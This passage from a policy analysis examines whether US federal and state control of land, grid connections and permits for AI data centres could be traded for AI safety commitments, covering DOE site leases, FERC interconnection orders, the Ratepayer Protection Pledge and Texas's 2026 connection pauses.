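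The Idaho solicitation kept little of the January order. According to *DOE Opportunity to Lease INL Land for AI Data Centers* (McDonald, Greenberg and colleagues, 2025), the department wanted "secure" infrastructure and projects that supported science, energy or national security. Applicants could discuss giving the department computing power, but did not have to. They would pay rent mainly in cash and could expect no direct funding.

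The department also told applicants they could seek a federal loan, but that talks with its loan office would not affect the lease. Keeping the two separate is the opposite of the joint offer that Clayton and colleagues describe. The department controlled both the land and the loans, and a loan for a power plant could have been worth far more to a developer than the land.

Idaho's solicitation offered up to 100,000 acres but no electricity. Hogan Lovells' *DOE opens the door to AI data centers and energy projects* reports that the department would not give developers access to its own distribution network, water rights or fibre connection. A developer had to bring an energy partner or find a utility, buy water rights in Idaho and arrange its own network.

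Oak Ridge was better placed because the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned utility, has 500-kilovolt lines there. In principle, the government could have offered the land and electricity together and asked for safety terms in return. But the solicitations left developers to secure their own connection agreements.

### The projects chosen in 2026

*Can the Grid Keep Up With AI?* (Lyons-Burt, 2026) reports that only two of the four sites had named partners by 9 October 2026. The department had expected to choose developers for Idaho by December 2025. It had also announced a much larger project at Portsmouth, Ohio, another former enrichment plant but not one of the four sites.

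| Site | Developer | Data centre | Planned power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portsmouth, Ohio | Consortium led by SoftBank, with the utility AEP | 10 GW | Includes 9.2 GW of gas |
| Savannah River, South Carolina | Amentum, an engineering contractor | 1 GW | About 2 GW on site, first gas and later nuclear |
| Paducah, Kentucky | Brookfield, an investment firm, with the power company NextEra | 1.8 GW | 2 GW of gas and up to 2.6 GW of batteries |

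The Portsmouth figures come from Rigzone's *DOE, Private Partners Launch $100B Data Center Project in Kentucky*, which adds that the project is part of a trade and investment agreement with Japan. Japanese funding of $33.3 billion will pay for the gas plants. The deal was mostly about money and did not visibly involve an AI model or its developer.

The National Nuclear Security Administration, which runs the Savannah River Site, chose Amentum in July 2026 to negotiate a lease there. MeriTalk's *NNSA Selects Amentum for AI Data Center Project* reports that a deal still depends on permits and on "safety and security reviews". Because the site once made tritium and plutonium for weapons, these reviews probably concern the site rather than any AI models run there.

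The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) lists the published terms for Paducah. The partners promised more than $100 billion of private investment, about 8,000 construction jobs and 600 permanent ones. They also promised to build more generating and storage capacity than the campus needs and send the surplus to the grid, in line with Trump's Ratepayer Protection Pledge, which is meant to keep data centres from raising household bills. The announcement contains no safety commitment. The administration obtained promises of outside audits in September 2026, but through a voluntary accord rather than a lease.

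Asking for a safety commitment at Paducah would have been awkward even if the department had wanted one. Brookfield trains no models, and WTOP News' *Federal government to turn a Kentucky uranium plant into an AI data* (2026) reports that the company was still discussing the data centre space with possible customers. A testing requirement for its tenants would have had the same drawback as one at Anthropic's Lake Mariner site.

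All three projects rely heavily on natural gas. None could have met the January order as planned unless the gas plants captured most of their carbon dioxide, and the Energy Department's announcement for Paducah does not mention carbon capture. The order's safety terms would not have prevented any of the three, though SoftBank's consortium would have had to report its many investors. This supports the view that the clean power requirement was the burdensome part of Biden's order. Under different terms, however, other developers might have bid with plans for solar or geothermal power.

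The projects are also far behind Biden's timetable. The department expects construction at Paducah to finish in 2031, and the partners say 2032, so the campus would reach full size four or five years after the January order's 2027 target. A clean-power requirement cannot explain this delay, since Paducah has none. The target was probably unrealistic for a site that size.

### RAND's study of 31 sites

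RAND's 2026 paper *AI Data Center Siting on Federal Lands* compares 12 sites that the War Department (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department) had offered for data centre leases with 17 Energy Department sites. It also covers a few private sites, for a total of 31. RAND, which has long worked for the US military, paid for the study itself.

The researchers first scored the War Department sites for energy supply, power systems, other inputs, environmental conditions and governance. They then modelled the cost of powering a 1 GW data centre at each of the 31 locations, comparing four ways of generating the electricity by the present value of their costs, meaning future costs added up in today's money. They also varied the size of the data centre, the cost of borrowing and the amount of cooling to see whether the ranking of sites changed.

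Nearly every site in both departments lacked enough existing generation for a gigawatt-scale data centre. No site was best under all conditions, but sites in the southwest did best in most scenarios, and several in the northeast were consistently near the bottom. At a gigawatt, the energy infrastructure cost about as much as building the data centre.

That last comparison appears to leave out the chips and servers, so it does not mean that power is half the cost of an AI project. Brookfield expects about 30% of the $100 billion at Paducah to go on construction and power, and the rest on equipment. If power took half of that 30%, as RAND's finding would suggest, it would be about 15% of the total, close to the 11% that Holbrook and colleagues estimate for an off-grid plant.

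The finding about generation also counts less against federal sites because few private sites have a spare gigawatt either. But RAND's results give little reason to think that most federal sites are better than the private alternatives.

RAND also held a workshop in which 14 people from government and industry worked through a scenario where a federally approved data centre faces local opposition, lawsuits and infrastructure disputes. They concluded that these problems could grow into overlapping legal, political and security crises. RAND recommends that agencies rank sites by their energy prospects before inviting bids, ask bidders how they will keep household bills down, and write formal guidelines on who is responsible for security. The last recommendation suggests that the departments were offering leases before they had settled who was responsible.

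### What land is worth without power

Suppose a developer wants 500 acres for a 1 GW campus and private land costs $50,000 an acre, or $25 million in total. If delay costs $1 billion a month, each day costs about $33 million, so opening one day earlier would be worth more to the developer than getting the land for free. Biden's order charged the market price for the land. A government that offers only bare land can therefore ask for almost nothing in return.

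Federal land could still be very valuable if it saved developers time. The old enrichment plants are the best candidates, because they used enormous amounts of electricity. Paducah already has transmission capacity, water, fibre and roads, which its developers say will considerably shorten the work. The existing lines save some construction and let the campus sell surplus power, but NextEra still has to build 2 GW of gas generation and wait for turbines, much as a developer in Texas would.

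Building on a federal site can also take longer. The developer must comply with federal environmental and historic-preservation laws and, at old nuclear sites, with contamination cleanup laws. The Energy Department does not expect to finish cleaning up Paducah until 2065, at a cost of about $17 billion. The department told applicants for the Idaho site that it would make liberal use of exemptions from lengthy environmental reviews, but Perkins Coie called the extent of federal fast-tracking a critical unanswered question. A developer on private land can avoid some of these reviews.

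The federal government also cannot guarantee that these sites will get electricity. Gibson Dunn pointed out in January 2025 that Biden's order did not address local distribution grids, which states generally regulate, or the many non-federal permits developers would need. The same problem remained in 2026 at Paducah, where the federal government owns the land and chose the developer, but the campus's power supply agreement still needs approval from the Kentucky Public Service Commission.

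## Grid connections and the Ratepayer Protection Pledge

The Kentucky commission's say over electricity at Paducah is normal for the United States, where a large grid connection depends on several bodies that answer to different governments.

### Who decides on a connection

Suppose a developer wants 500 MW for a site in Loudoun County, Virginia, which has the country's densest cluster of data centres. It applies to the local utility, probably Dominion Energy, which owns the lines and works out what it would have to build. Dominion reports the expected demand to PJM Interconnection, which runs the high-voltage network and the wholesale electricity market in 13 mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states and the District of Columbia. Virginia's utility commission regulates what Dominion charges its customers. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates the interstate network and wholesale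 sales, so it has to approve PJM's tariff, which sets PJM's prices and terms of service.

| Body | What it decides | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Utility | Local lines, studies and connection dates | State law generally obliges it to serve customers in its area |
| Regional grid operator | Use and planning of the high-voltage network | FERC has to approve its terms |
| State commission | Retail prices and retail service | No power over interstate transmission terms |
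| FERC | Interstate transmission and wholesale terms | Retail service and siting belong to the states |

The county also has to allow the building.

Refusing a connection is harder than delaying one. PJM's independent market monitor asked FERC to declare that PJM may deny service to large customers it cannot supply reliably. FERC rejected the complaint on 23 March 2026 because the monitor had not shown that PJM's rules were unlawful without that authority, according to RTO Insider's *FERC Denies Monitor Complaint to Establish PJM Authority to Reject Large Loads* (2026). PJM therefore had no recognised right to turn away a data centre for lack of electricity, let alone because of the AI model inside it.

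No single official can offer a developer a shorter wait in return for something, because the power to do so is split among these bodies.

The split also varies by region. FERC oversees six regional grid operators. In much of the Southeast and West, utilities or federal agencies run the network, and Texas has its own grid, mostly outside FERC's jurisdiction.

### The Energy Department's request and FERC's answer

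The Trump administration wanted FERC to take charge of grid connections. On 23 October 2025 the Energy Secretary, Chris Wright, sent FERC a draft plan for a national rule under section 403 of the Department of Energy Organization Act, according to the law firm White & Case. Section 403 lets the Secretary propose a rule, but FERC makes the final decision.

Wright's plan covered customers of 20 MW or more and set out fourteen principles. Foley & Lardner's *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection* (2026) describes several of them. Every applicant would go through a standard study, pay a deposit, show that its project was ready, and pay a penalty if it withdrew. These terms would discourage the speculative requests that had clogged the connection queue. Large customers would also pay the full cost of the network upgrades they needed. The principles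 dealt with speed, cost and reliability, and none concerned what a customer did with the electricity.

FERC had historically declined to regulate how retail customers connect to the grid. The Energy Department argued that FERC had the authority to do so, and many in the industry expected a broad national rule. FERC received over 3,500 pages of comments on the idea.

While those comments came in, FERC decided a narrower dispute about co-location, which means building a data centre next to a power station and connecting the two directly. On 18 December 2025 it found PJM's tariff unjust and unreasonable because the terms for such sites were unclear and inconsistent. FERC made no finding on whether the region would have enough power stations, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Orders PJM to Establish Terms and Conditions in Its Tariff* (2025). Akin Gump's *FERC Clears the Way for Co-Location*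 reports that FERC also left open whether it had authority over connecting retail customers.

FERC answered Wright's wider request on 18 June 2026, nearly eight months after he made it, with six separate orders in place of a national rule. The order to PJM cites "a host of urgent challenges" in serving large customers while keeping electricity reliable and affordable (FERC (2026)). FERC told each operator and the owners of its lines to defend their existing rules or propose changes in five areas:

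1. applications and studies, including ways to deter speculative requests;
2. protection for other customers from the cost of upgrades that a data centre causes, for instance through deposits and repayment contracts;
3. clear terms for data centres that share a site with a power station or generate their own power;
4. new kinds of service for customers willing to limit what they draw from the network;
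5. joint studies of new power stations and the large customers nearby that they would serve.

The orders for PJM and for the Southwest Power Pool, which covers much of the central United States, were shorter because FERC had already dealt with some of these subjects there.

The orders imposed no new rules by themselves. Under section 206 of the Federal Power Act, FERC can impose a new tariff only after finding the existing one unjust, unreasonable or unduly discriminatory. Under section 205, an operator proposes its own terms and FERC accepts them if they are reasonable. FERC encouraged the operators to use section 205, but its commissioners made clear that they could impose solutions on operators that failed to act. "I say this not as a threat, but as a statement of duty," Commissioner David LaCerte said (Howland (2026), in *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision*).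 Sorg and Paullin (2026), in *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules*, concluded that FERC had stopped short of what the administration wanted but had put the operators on a "short leash".

FERC also promised to protect deals that developers and utilities had already signed or were negotiating. The promise reassured investors, but it exempted the developers that had moved fastest, including the largest ones, from any later terms.

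All six operators had filed proposals by 1 December 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026). Howland's *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (2026) reports that PJM proposed to study large customers and new power stations together in a one-year review. Most of the proposals still need FERC's approval.

### Faster connection for customers who cut demand

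A customer with ordinary, or firm, service can draw its full amount of power at any hour, so the network must be able to supply that amount on the hottest afternoon of the year before the customer can start. The network has spare capacity in most other hours. A customer that agrees to stop drawing power in the few difficult hours can therefore often connect before the new lines are finished. Foley & Lardner's *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM* names this faster start as a main benefit of the December order.

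FERC told PJM to offer three such services, initially for co-located sites. National Law Review's *FERC Takes Further Action on Co-Located Load* (2026) explains how FERC refined them in June:

- Interim service lets a customer connect while the network upgrades are under way, and converts to firm service when they are complete.
- Firm contract demand gives a customer a fixed amount of firm service. A 500 MW campus with 400 MW of its own generation might reserve 100 MW.
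- Non-firm contract demand lets a customer reserve any amount, even zero, at a lower price, but PJM can interrupt it before it interrupts firm customers.

In June, FERC also extended these services to other sites with their own generation.

Customers might ignore an instruction to cut demand, so FERC required equipment that automatically holds each site to its limit. PJM wanted to end a customer's service after one failure, but FERC insisted on a second chance. In its November filing, PJM proposed that customers cut demand within five minutes of an instruction. The first failure would bring a 120-day suspension, and the second would end the service. At the earlier estimate of $1 billion a month for 1 GW of idle chips, a suspension would cost about $4 billion unless the site could run on its own power.

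PJM first wanted to start the three services in June 2029, which would have been too late for much of the current shortage. FERC urged it to go faster, and PJM has now requested March 2027 for several of its changes and later dates for others.

The Southwest Power Pool already had FERC's approval for an interruptible service that can last up to seven years. In its new filing it proposed another, for places where no upgrades are needed, that requires the customer to stop drawing power whenever the local price rises above $25 per megawatt-hour. That trigger price is well below those other operators proposed, so a data centre would need plenty of its own generation to accept the service.

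Ostrovsky's figure for what flexible data centres could offer the grid assumes that they give up 0.25% of their yearly consumption. At that rate, a 1 GW site earning $12 billion a year would lose about $30 million a year. Opening one month earlier would earn it $1 billion, as much as it would lose in 33 years of such interruptions. Interruptions could be much more frequent where power stations are scarce. But even if they took 5% of the year, the site would lose $1.2 billion over two years, compared with $24 billion if it spent those years waiting for new lines. A developer with its own engines would lose less, because it could keep computing during interruptions.

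Here the developer makes a promise in exchange for access, and it gains far more than it gives up. In the terms of the first section, the cost *C* is tiny compared with *V* − *A*, so FERC could in principle have asked for much more. The promise it asked for directly reduces the strain on the network.

### The Ratepayer Protection Pledge

The White House instead bargained over the effect of data centres on other people's electricity bills. PJM's capacity auctions, which pay power stations to be available at peak times, had reached record prices. Early in 2026 the Energy Department and a bipartisan group of mid-Atlantic governors pressed data centre companies to sign 15-year contracts for power from new plants. The Information reported that the effort was expected to produce $15 billion of new power stations.

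On 4 March 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge*. It contains five promises:

1. Companies will build, bring or buy new power supply for their data centres and pay its full cost.
2. They will pay for all the new power lines and network upgrades their data centres require.
3. They will negotiate separate rates with utilities and states, and pay for the power and equipment set aside for them "whether they use the electricity or not".
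4. They will hire locally and train workers.
5. They will work with grid operators and, whenever possible, make their back-up generators available during shortages.

Promise 3 matters most for households. If a utility builds a $500 million line for a data centre that never opens, its other customers may have to pay for the line through their bills. A contract that makes the data centre company pay for the line either way moves that risk to the company.

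The pledge has no legal force. It names no regulator, deadline or penalty, and assigns no one to check whether companies comply. The National calls it non-binding. A company can bind itself later by signing a contract with a utility, but the obligation would then come from the contract, and the pledge would add little.

The pledge also offers the companies nothing specific in return, neither connection dates nor priority in the queue. Some had reasons to make these promises anyway. Microsoft had already said in January that it would pay more for electricity and help fund grid expansion. Google had agreed to buy a power producer, Intersect, for $4.8 billion, and was asking federal regulators to speed up approval of data centres that brought their own power. The administration probably gained less than the pledge's five promises suggest, because the promises partly described what the richest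 companies were already doing.

The White House's July version added 23 governors, all Republicans, who promised to apply the principles "to the greatest extent possible in our respective positions". Governors matter because state commissions set retail rates, although a governor usually can't order a commission to decide a case a particular way. Only four of the 23 govern states in PJM's area (Indiana, Ohio, Tennessee and West Virginia), and Virginia's governor did not sign. Several utilities in PJM's area also joined the pledge, including Dominion, Exelon and American Electric Power (Howland, 2026, *DOE Presses PJM On Ratepayer Protections From Large Load Costs*).

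The Energy Department then tried to use the pledge in a legal dispute. PJM's auction in July 2026 had fallen 6,831 MW short of the capacity it needed for 2028–29, and PJM planned to fill the gap with a one-time purchase from new power stations. On 29 September FERC suspended the plan for five months, largely because PJM had not shown that it would charge the right customers (National Law Review's *FERC Suspends PJM’s Reliability Backstop Auction* (2026)). A week later the department told FERC in a filing that under the pledge large customers "must fund" the generation they require. The filing appears to have been the department's first such statement of position in at least five years.

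The department cited a voluntary promise as if it were an obligation. The promise may have helped politically, but FERC had raised the cost problem before the department filed. Wright had also proposed in his October 2025 request, more than four months before the companies signed, that large customers pay for all their network upgrades.

The operators' November filings would turn parts of the pledge into enforceable terms. The operators for New England and the Midcontinent region, which covers much of the Midwest and several southern states, proposed contracts that recover upgrade costs from the customer. New England would also charge an exit fee and require customers with firm service to bring new power supply. The Southwest Power Pool would cap what other customers in the region pay towards an upgrade at $500,000 per megawatt of new demand or $25 million, whichever is lower. If a 500 MW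 data centre needed $100 million of upgrades, the $25 million cap would apply and the data centre would be responsible for the other $75 million over as long as 40 years. These terms would apply to every large customer, whether or not it had signed the pledge.

The cost is small by the AI industry's standards. FERC accepted an average price of up to $555 per megawatt of capacity per day for PJM's one-time purchase. At that price, the whole shortfall would cost about $1.4 billion a year for up to 15 years. A data centre that paid for 1 GW of it would owe about $200 million a year, less than 2% of the $12 billion it might earn.

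### October 2026: curtailment and the emergency order

In July, PJM's board announced a plan under which new large customers would bring their own new capacity. Those that did not could still connect, but as a grid emergency approached, PJM could cut off their power before anyone else's.

On 9 October 2026, FERC rejected most of PJM's plan for connecting large loads (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). It accepted only a registry in which utilities record customers of 50 MW or more. FERC said the curtailment rules would "intrude on state jurisdiction over retail rates and appear to discriminate against large loads" (T&D World, *Largest US Grid Operator PJM Triggers ‘Maximum Gen Alert’*).

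The decision looks odd given FERC's enthusiasm for interruptible service, since in both cases a data centre connects sooner and accepts power cuts. The difference seems to be that PJM's plan would have determined which of a utility's retail customers lost power, which is for the states to decide. FERC does regulate the sale of transmission service, so it can offer a cheaper, interruptible version that customers are free to choose.

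David Rosner, one of the federal commissioners, agreed with PJM that data centres without critical functions should lose power before ordinary customers. But he said that state regulators, not his agency, had to write the rule (Fox 32 Chicago's *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers*).

Three days after the rejection, the Energy Department issued an emergency order for PJM's area. Unusually warm weather had arrived while many power stations were closed for autumn maintenance. The order, in force from 13 to 16 October, let PJM direct power stations to run. As a last resort before declaring the highest level of emergency, PJM could also direct data centres and other large customers to switch to their back-up generators, freeing grid power for others. The department estimated that the country had more than 35 GW of unused back-up generation, about five times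 PJM's shortfall for 2028–29, though much of it is outside PJM's area. PJM's own alert required no action from customers.

The pledge's fifth promise already included making back-up generators available "whenever possible", but for four days in October the government did not have to rely on it. The Energy Secretary's emergency power comes closer than anything else in this episode to giving one official control of electricity, but he can use it only for a short time and only to prevent outages. He could not have offered to extend a developer's supply in return for a model evaluation.

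### Could a regulator require model testing?

Suppose PJM proposed a tariff term requiring the operator of any site above 50 MW to show that an outside body has tested the frontier models trained there. FERC would have to decide whether the term was just and reasonable and whether it discriminated unduly between customers.

The term would probably fail on relevance. In *NAACP v. Federal Power Commission* (1976), civil rights groups wanted FERC's predecessor to forbid job discrimination by the companies it regulated. The US Supreme Court held that the agency's duty to serve the public interest did not give it a general mandate to promote the public welfare. It could consider discrimination only where it affected matters such as the companies' costs and rates. Job discrimination was already illegal, and the agency regulated the companies involved. Model testing is further from FERC's duties,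 since no federal law requires it and the developer is usually only a customer, or a customer's tenant.

A testing rule would also be hard to defend against a claim of discrimination. The Federal Power Act allows different treatment where customers differ in ways that matter to the service. For example, a site that can cut its demand in five minutes puts less strain on the network than one that can't. But two 500 MW data centres with the same equipment and the same pattern of demand put the same strain on it, even if one trains a frontier model and the other recommends videos. FERC thought that PJM's curtailment plan appeared to discriminate against large customers, although that plan was about reliability. A testing rule would single out a much smaller group for a reason unrelated to electricity.

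Offering a faster connection to developers that volunteered for testing would not avoid the problem, because the Act forbids undue preference as well as undue refusal. Interruptible customers can connect early because their agreement to have their supply cut when needed reduces what the network has to build, whereas a promise to test a model frees up no capacity.

The best argument for a testing term is probably reliability. Frontier models have become good at hacking, and FERC already approves mandatory cybersecurity standards for the grid. A regulator could argue that a model able to attack grid control systems threatens the network, so testing for that ability is part of FERC's job. But the danger doesn't depend on where the developer connects to the grid. A model trained with power from gas engines in Texas could attack PJM's network as easily as one trained in Virginia, so a condition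 on Virginia's connections would mostly push training elsewhere. FERC could more easily defend rules that protect the grid's control systems from any attacker.

Technical rules on the data centre itself are much safer legally. Grid operators can require equipment to smooth swings in demand like those at xAI's Memphis site, meters that report the load continuously, and proof that the site will stay connected through a brief voltage dip. These requirements would not show what the site was computing.

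State commissions work under similar standards of reasonable and non-discriminatory service, so they would face much the same objections. A state legislature or Congress could change the standard, for instance by forbidding utilities to serve untested developers. A direct order to test would also cover developers that generate their own power.

### What access was traded for

By December 2026, the federal push over grid connections had produced several arrangements of very different strength.

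| Arrangement | What large customers give | What they get | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interruptible service | Cuts in demand on instruction | Connection before upgrades are complete | In force in the Southwest Power Pool, mostly proposed elsewhere |
| Upgrade contracts | Deposits, upgrade costs, exit fees | A connection on otherwise ordinary terms | Mostly proposed |
| PJM's one-time purchase | Possibly a larger share of the cost of new power stations | A region with enough supply | Suspended until 28 February 2027 |
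| Ratepayer Protection Pledge | New supply, upgrade costs, local hiring, back-up power | Nothing specified | None |
| October emergency order | Back-up generation if PJM directed it | Nothing specified | Binding for four days |

Governments traded access for payment, new supply and flexibility, but none of these arrangements includes a safety commitment. Cost does not seem to be the reason. For example, a 1 GW site might pay $200 million a year for capacity and lose $30 million a year to interruptions. Over 15 years, at an 8% interest rate, those costs are worth about $2 billion today, roughly half of the $4 billion a developer would accept before building its own plant. Upgrade charges would use up some of the remaining $2 billion, but the developer could probably still afford outside audits.

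The obstacle for FERC is legal. The White House faced no such limit when it wrote a voluntary pledge, and could have added a sixth promise on model testing at the signing in March. Four of the seven companies, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, agreed to outside audits in the September accord without being offered electricity.

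## Texas and local limits on data centre sites

In most of the United States no single government controls grid connections, but the Texas state government comes close to doing so. Most of Texas has its own grid, almost entirely within the state's borders, so FERC's June 2026 orders did not cover it. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs that grid under state law, the Public Utility Commission of Texas supervises ERCOT, and the governor appoints the commissioners. In August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott halted large data centre connections with a two-page letter.

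### From 63 GW to 474 GW

At the end of 2024, large new customers had asked ERCOT for 63 GW. By June 2026 the queue had grown to 474 GW, about 90% of it for data centres, according to Ryan McEntush of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Record demand on the ERCOT grid, set in July 2026, is 91 GW. ERCOT had designed its reviews for 40 to 50 large customers at a time, but by mid-November 2025 it had received 225 new requests that year.

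The legislature had already tried to shorten the queue for grid connections. Senate Bill 6, which became law in 2025, requires applicants to prove that they control a site, to pay for most of the grid upgrades they need, and to accept being cut off in an emergency, according to *Texas' First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX's $24B Starbase Project* (Kern, 2026). They must also disclose duplicate requests elsewhere in Texas. In June 2026 the commission approved Batch Zero, a joint study in which ERCOT would assess customers of 75 MW or more together and divide the available capacity among them.

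Holding a place in the queue is still cheap. Under rules in force since 8 October 2026, a 1 GW project pays a $100,000 study fee and a $50 million deposit. If it falls two years behind and loses its capacity, it forfeits a fifth of the deposit, or $10 million, plus whatever the utility has already spent. An earlier draft of the rules would have kept 80% of the remaining deposit when a project withdrew, according to National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026), and legislators and developers objected. At the earlier estimate of $1 billion a month for 1 GW of idle chips, even a 1% chance of opening a month sooner is worth $10 million, as much as the forfeited part of the deposit.

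ERCOT first sorted the requests in September 2026, and the results show how much of the queue is speculative. The table gives those results alongside the number of projects that had passed every ERCOT step except final permission to switch on.

| Requests to ERCOT | Projects | GW |
|---|---|---|
| Whole queue, August 2026 | over 1,800 | 474 |
| Excluded from Batch Zero | 373 | 302.2 |
| Included, but needing further study | 158 | 127.9 |
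| Included, and already studied enough to connect | 204 | 66.4 |
| Data centres and crypto mines waiting only for permission to switch on | 17 | 6.6 |

The three middle rows come from National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*. They add up to about 496 GW, more than the 474 GW queue, so they are not shares of it. *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers* (Weber, 2026) gives a slightly lower total for the included projects and notes that ERCOT expects the numbers to change. Some projects were excluded because their developers lacked a required study or missed a deadline, so an excluded project may still be real. Inclusion is also weak evidence that a project is real, since the included projects together request twice as much power as Texas has ever used.

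The size of the queue is therefore a poor measure of scarcity. The 66.4 GW in the fourth row is a better guide, because most of the developers behind it had to declare that they had ordered equipment, signed contractors and found a customer. It is still about three times the 21 GW that Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect the whole country to add in 2026. Weak applications also lengthen the wait for serious ones. ERCOT found only about 18% of the first 290 technical models it reviewed acceptable as submitted. Some of the shortage in Texas is a shortage of engineers' time, which the state can ease by rejecting bad applications, but doing so also reduces what it can charge for a place in the queue.

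### The governor's two pauses

On 3 August, three months before he faced an election, Abbott wrote to the commission and ERCOT, telling them to audit every data centre in the connection process before any more moved forward. He cited grid stability and complained that some data centres had not answered a state survey on water and power. Only 28 of 377 companies had answered it by June.

Abbott (2026) asked each project for information on five subjects:

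- tax breaks and other public money;
- electricity use and on-site generation;
- water use and cooling;
- noise, light, traffic and other effects on neighbours;
- ownership.

The letter does not mention AI models or what the computers would be used for.

ERCOT suspended Batch Zero the same day and stopped approving the start of service for data centres and crypto mines of 75 MW or more. ERCOT (2026) told the commission on 20 August that projects between 25 and 75 MW could still connect, as could factories and other large customers. The pause did not apply to the roughly 50 Texas counties on other grids, and probably not to sites that planned to stay off the grid entirely. Gibson Dunn's *What Governor Abbott's Data Center Audit Directive Means for ERCOT* (2026) stressed that the order was an audit and "not a moratorium", but it had the same effect as a moratorium on the 17 projects waiting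 only for permission. If 1 GW of their planned 6.6 GW had chips installed and ready, its owners would have lost about $4 billion by early December.

On 21 September Abbott also told the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality, which issues air permits, to stop approving permits for data centres until ERCOT finished its review. A developer waiting for a grid connection could therefore no longer get a new permit for its own gas engines. In the earlier example of a 1 GW site, control of both the connection and the air permit raised the limit on a state's terms from $4 billion to $24 billion. Texas was close to that position for eight weeks, at least with developers that could not easily leave.

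The state enforced the permit pause unevenly. Kern cites a report by the campaign groups FracTracker and Public Citizen that the agency mailed preliminary approvals for three gas plants within days of the letter. Abbott's press secretary denied that the agency had approved any permits. Chevron, which plans a gas plant for a Microsoft campus in West Texas, still said that the pause could delay its final investment decision into 2027.

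Abbott lost the election on 3 November to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who had promised to keep data centre approvals on hold until legislators passed stricter laws. Ten days later his office told the environmental agency that ERCOT had finished collecting information, and by 16 November the agency was reviewing permits again. The first permit after reviews resumed appears to have gone to a $24 billion SpaceX project. The pause on grid connections did not appear to have ended by late November. ERCOT was due to report by 10 December, the commission was to discuss the findings on 17 December, and Hinojosa was to take office on 19 January 2027.

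### What the threat obtained

The two pauses give unusually clear evidence that withholding access can get companies to respond. Before them, about 7% of companies had answered the state's survey. Once projects could lose their connection for refusing to answer, 93% of 465 projects responded by 5 November and 95% by early December, even though this questionnaire had more than 250 questions. One percentage counts companies and the others count projects, so the comparison isn't exact, but the gap is too large for that difference to explain.

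ERCOT then asked more than 400 projects for permission to publish their individual answers. This was optional, and six had agreed by 3 December, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). ERCOT's vice president, Chad Seely, partly blamed a request for exact coordinates, which ERCOT replaced with the county. Even so, most of the developers, which had answered 250 questions under threat of refusal, declined this much simpler request.

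In August Abbott announced that the Data Center Coalition would comply with his directives. According to Octus, a financial news service, the coalition's members include CoreWeave and Crusoe, which built OpenAI's campus in Abilene. The commitment added little to members' obligations, because Senate Bill 6 already required much of what Abbott asked for. Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers* (2026) reports that most of the measures the commission listed for him in July came from that law and had begun before he intervened.

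### Data centres beside power plants

Texas's Senate Bill 6 requires large new customers to get approval from the state's Public Utility Commission before drawing power directly from an existing power plant. ERCOT has 120 days to study the request, and the commission then has 60 days to approve it, reject it or set conditions. Crusoe's lawyers objected that this would add a 180-day delay for developers that had already invested billions.

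By May 2026 the commission had approved two such arrangements, according to a June summary by ERCOT. One links a 265 MW data centre to a wind farm of about the same size in Armstrong County. The other, in Freestone County, lets a 760 MW data centre draw on a 1,099 MW gas plant. Within 30 minutes of an emergency instruction from ERCOT, each data centre must cut its demand or switch to backup power, and each power plant must send its full output to the grid. The data centres receive no payment for complying.

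Crusoe, which is building the Armstrong County site for Google, then applied to add a second data centre of 260 MW. It argued that the same rule should not apply because the two buildings would together use about 525 MW, while the wind farm could produce only 265.5 MW. The commission disagreed in July and required the second building to be able to cut its whole load, by physically disconnecting if necessary, according to the trade publication Utility Dive. In an emergency, the site would therefore free up nearly twice as much power as the wind farm can generate.

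These terms survived objections from some of the richest companies in the industry, probably because losing a few hours of work is far less expensive than waiting for an ordinary connection, as it is with interruptible service elsewhere.

### Moratoria in other places

Elsewhere, local politics has made sites scarce even where land is plentiful. In mid-July 2026, New York became the first state to stop new large data centres, with a one-year moratorium, and 127 other US jurisdictions had similar moratoria by early August. *Data center energy constraints and moratoriums are mounting* (Korolov, 2026) takes that count from a public tracker. The count is a poor measure of how much capacity the moratoria block, since a rural county with no applications counts the same as one with five.

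Korolov also cites Data Center Watch, which counted at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that opponents or officials blocked or delayed in the first quarter of 2026, roughly as many as in all of 2025. At about $45 billion per gigawatt, the $130 billion represents about 3 GW of capacity if it includes chips, and could represent several times more if it covers only buildings and power. Many of these projects were only delayed, so developers permanently lost less than these totals.

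New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, cited rising bills, pressure on natural resources and uncertainty as her reasons. The state plans to use the year to study energy demand and to make data centres either pay more for electricity or supply their own. In Texas, Hill County became the first county to freeze new data centre construction, according to Andi's Market Intel, a newsletter on the state's power market. Residents elsewhere in the state have objected to noise, light, air pollution and water use during droughts. Others want officials to publish their agreements with developers, and some legislators have put this demand into bills for 2027.

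None of these demands concerns AI safety. A neighbour of a data centre hears the turbines and pays the electricity bill, but faces no more danger from a model trained there than someone a thousand miles away. Local officials therefore have little reason to use their leverage to demand model testing, and voters would probably not reward them for it.

Moratoria also push projects towards places without them. If New York refuses a 1 GW campus, a county in another state that can offer a grid connection becomes more valuable to the developer and could ask for more in return, though the counties that stay open tend to be those that most want the investment.

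### Competing with tax relief

Many states and counties offer developers financial incentives to build there. Texas exempts the equipment of large data centres from its 6.25% sales tax if they meet certain investment and job thresholds. For a 1 GW site with roughly $35 billion of chips, the exemption would be worth about $2.2 billion if the whole purchase qualified. That is more than half of the $4 billion that the developer might have been willing to pay for a connection ready on time.

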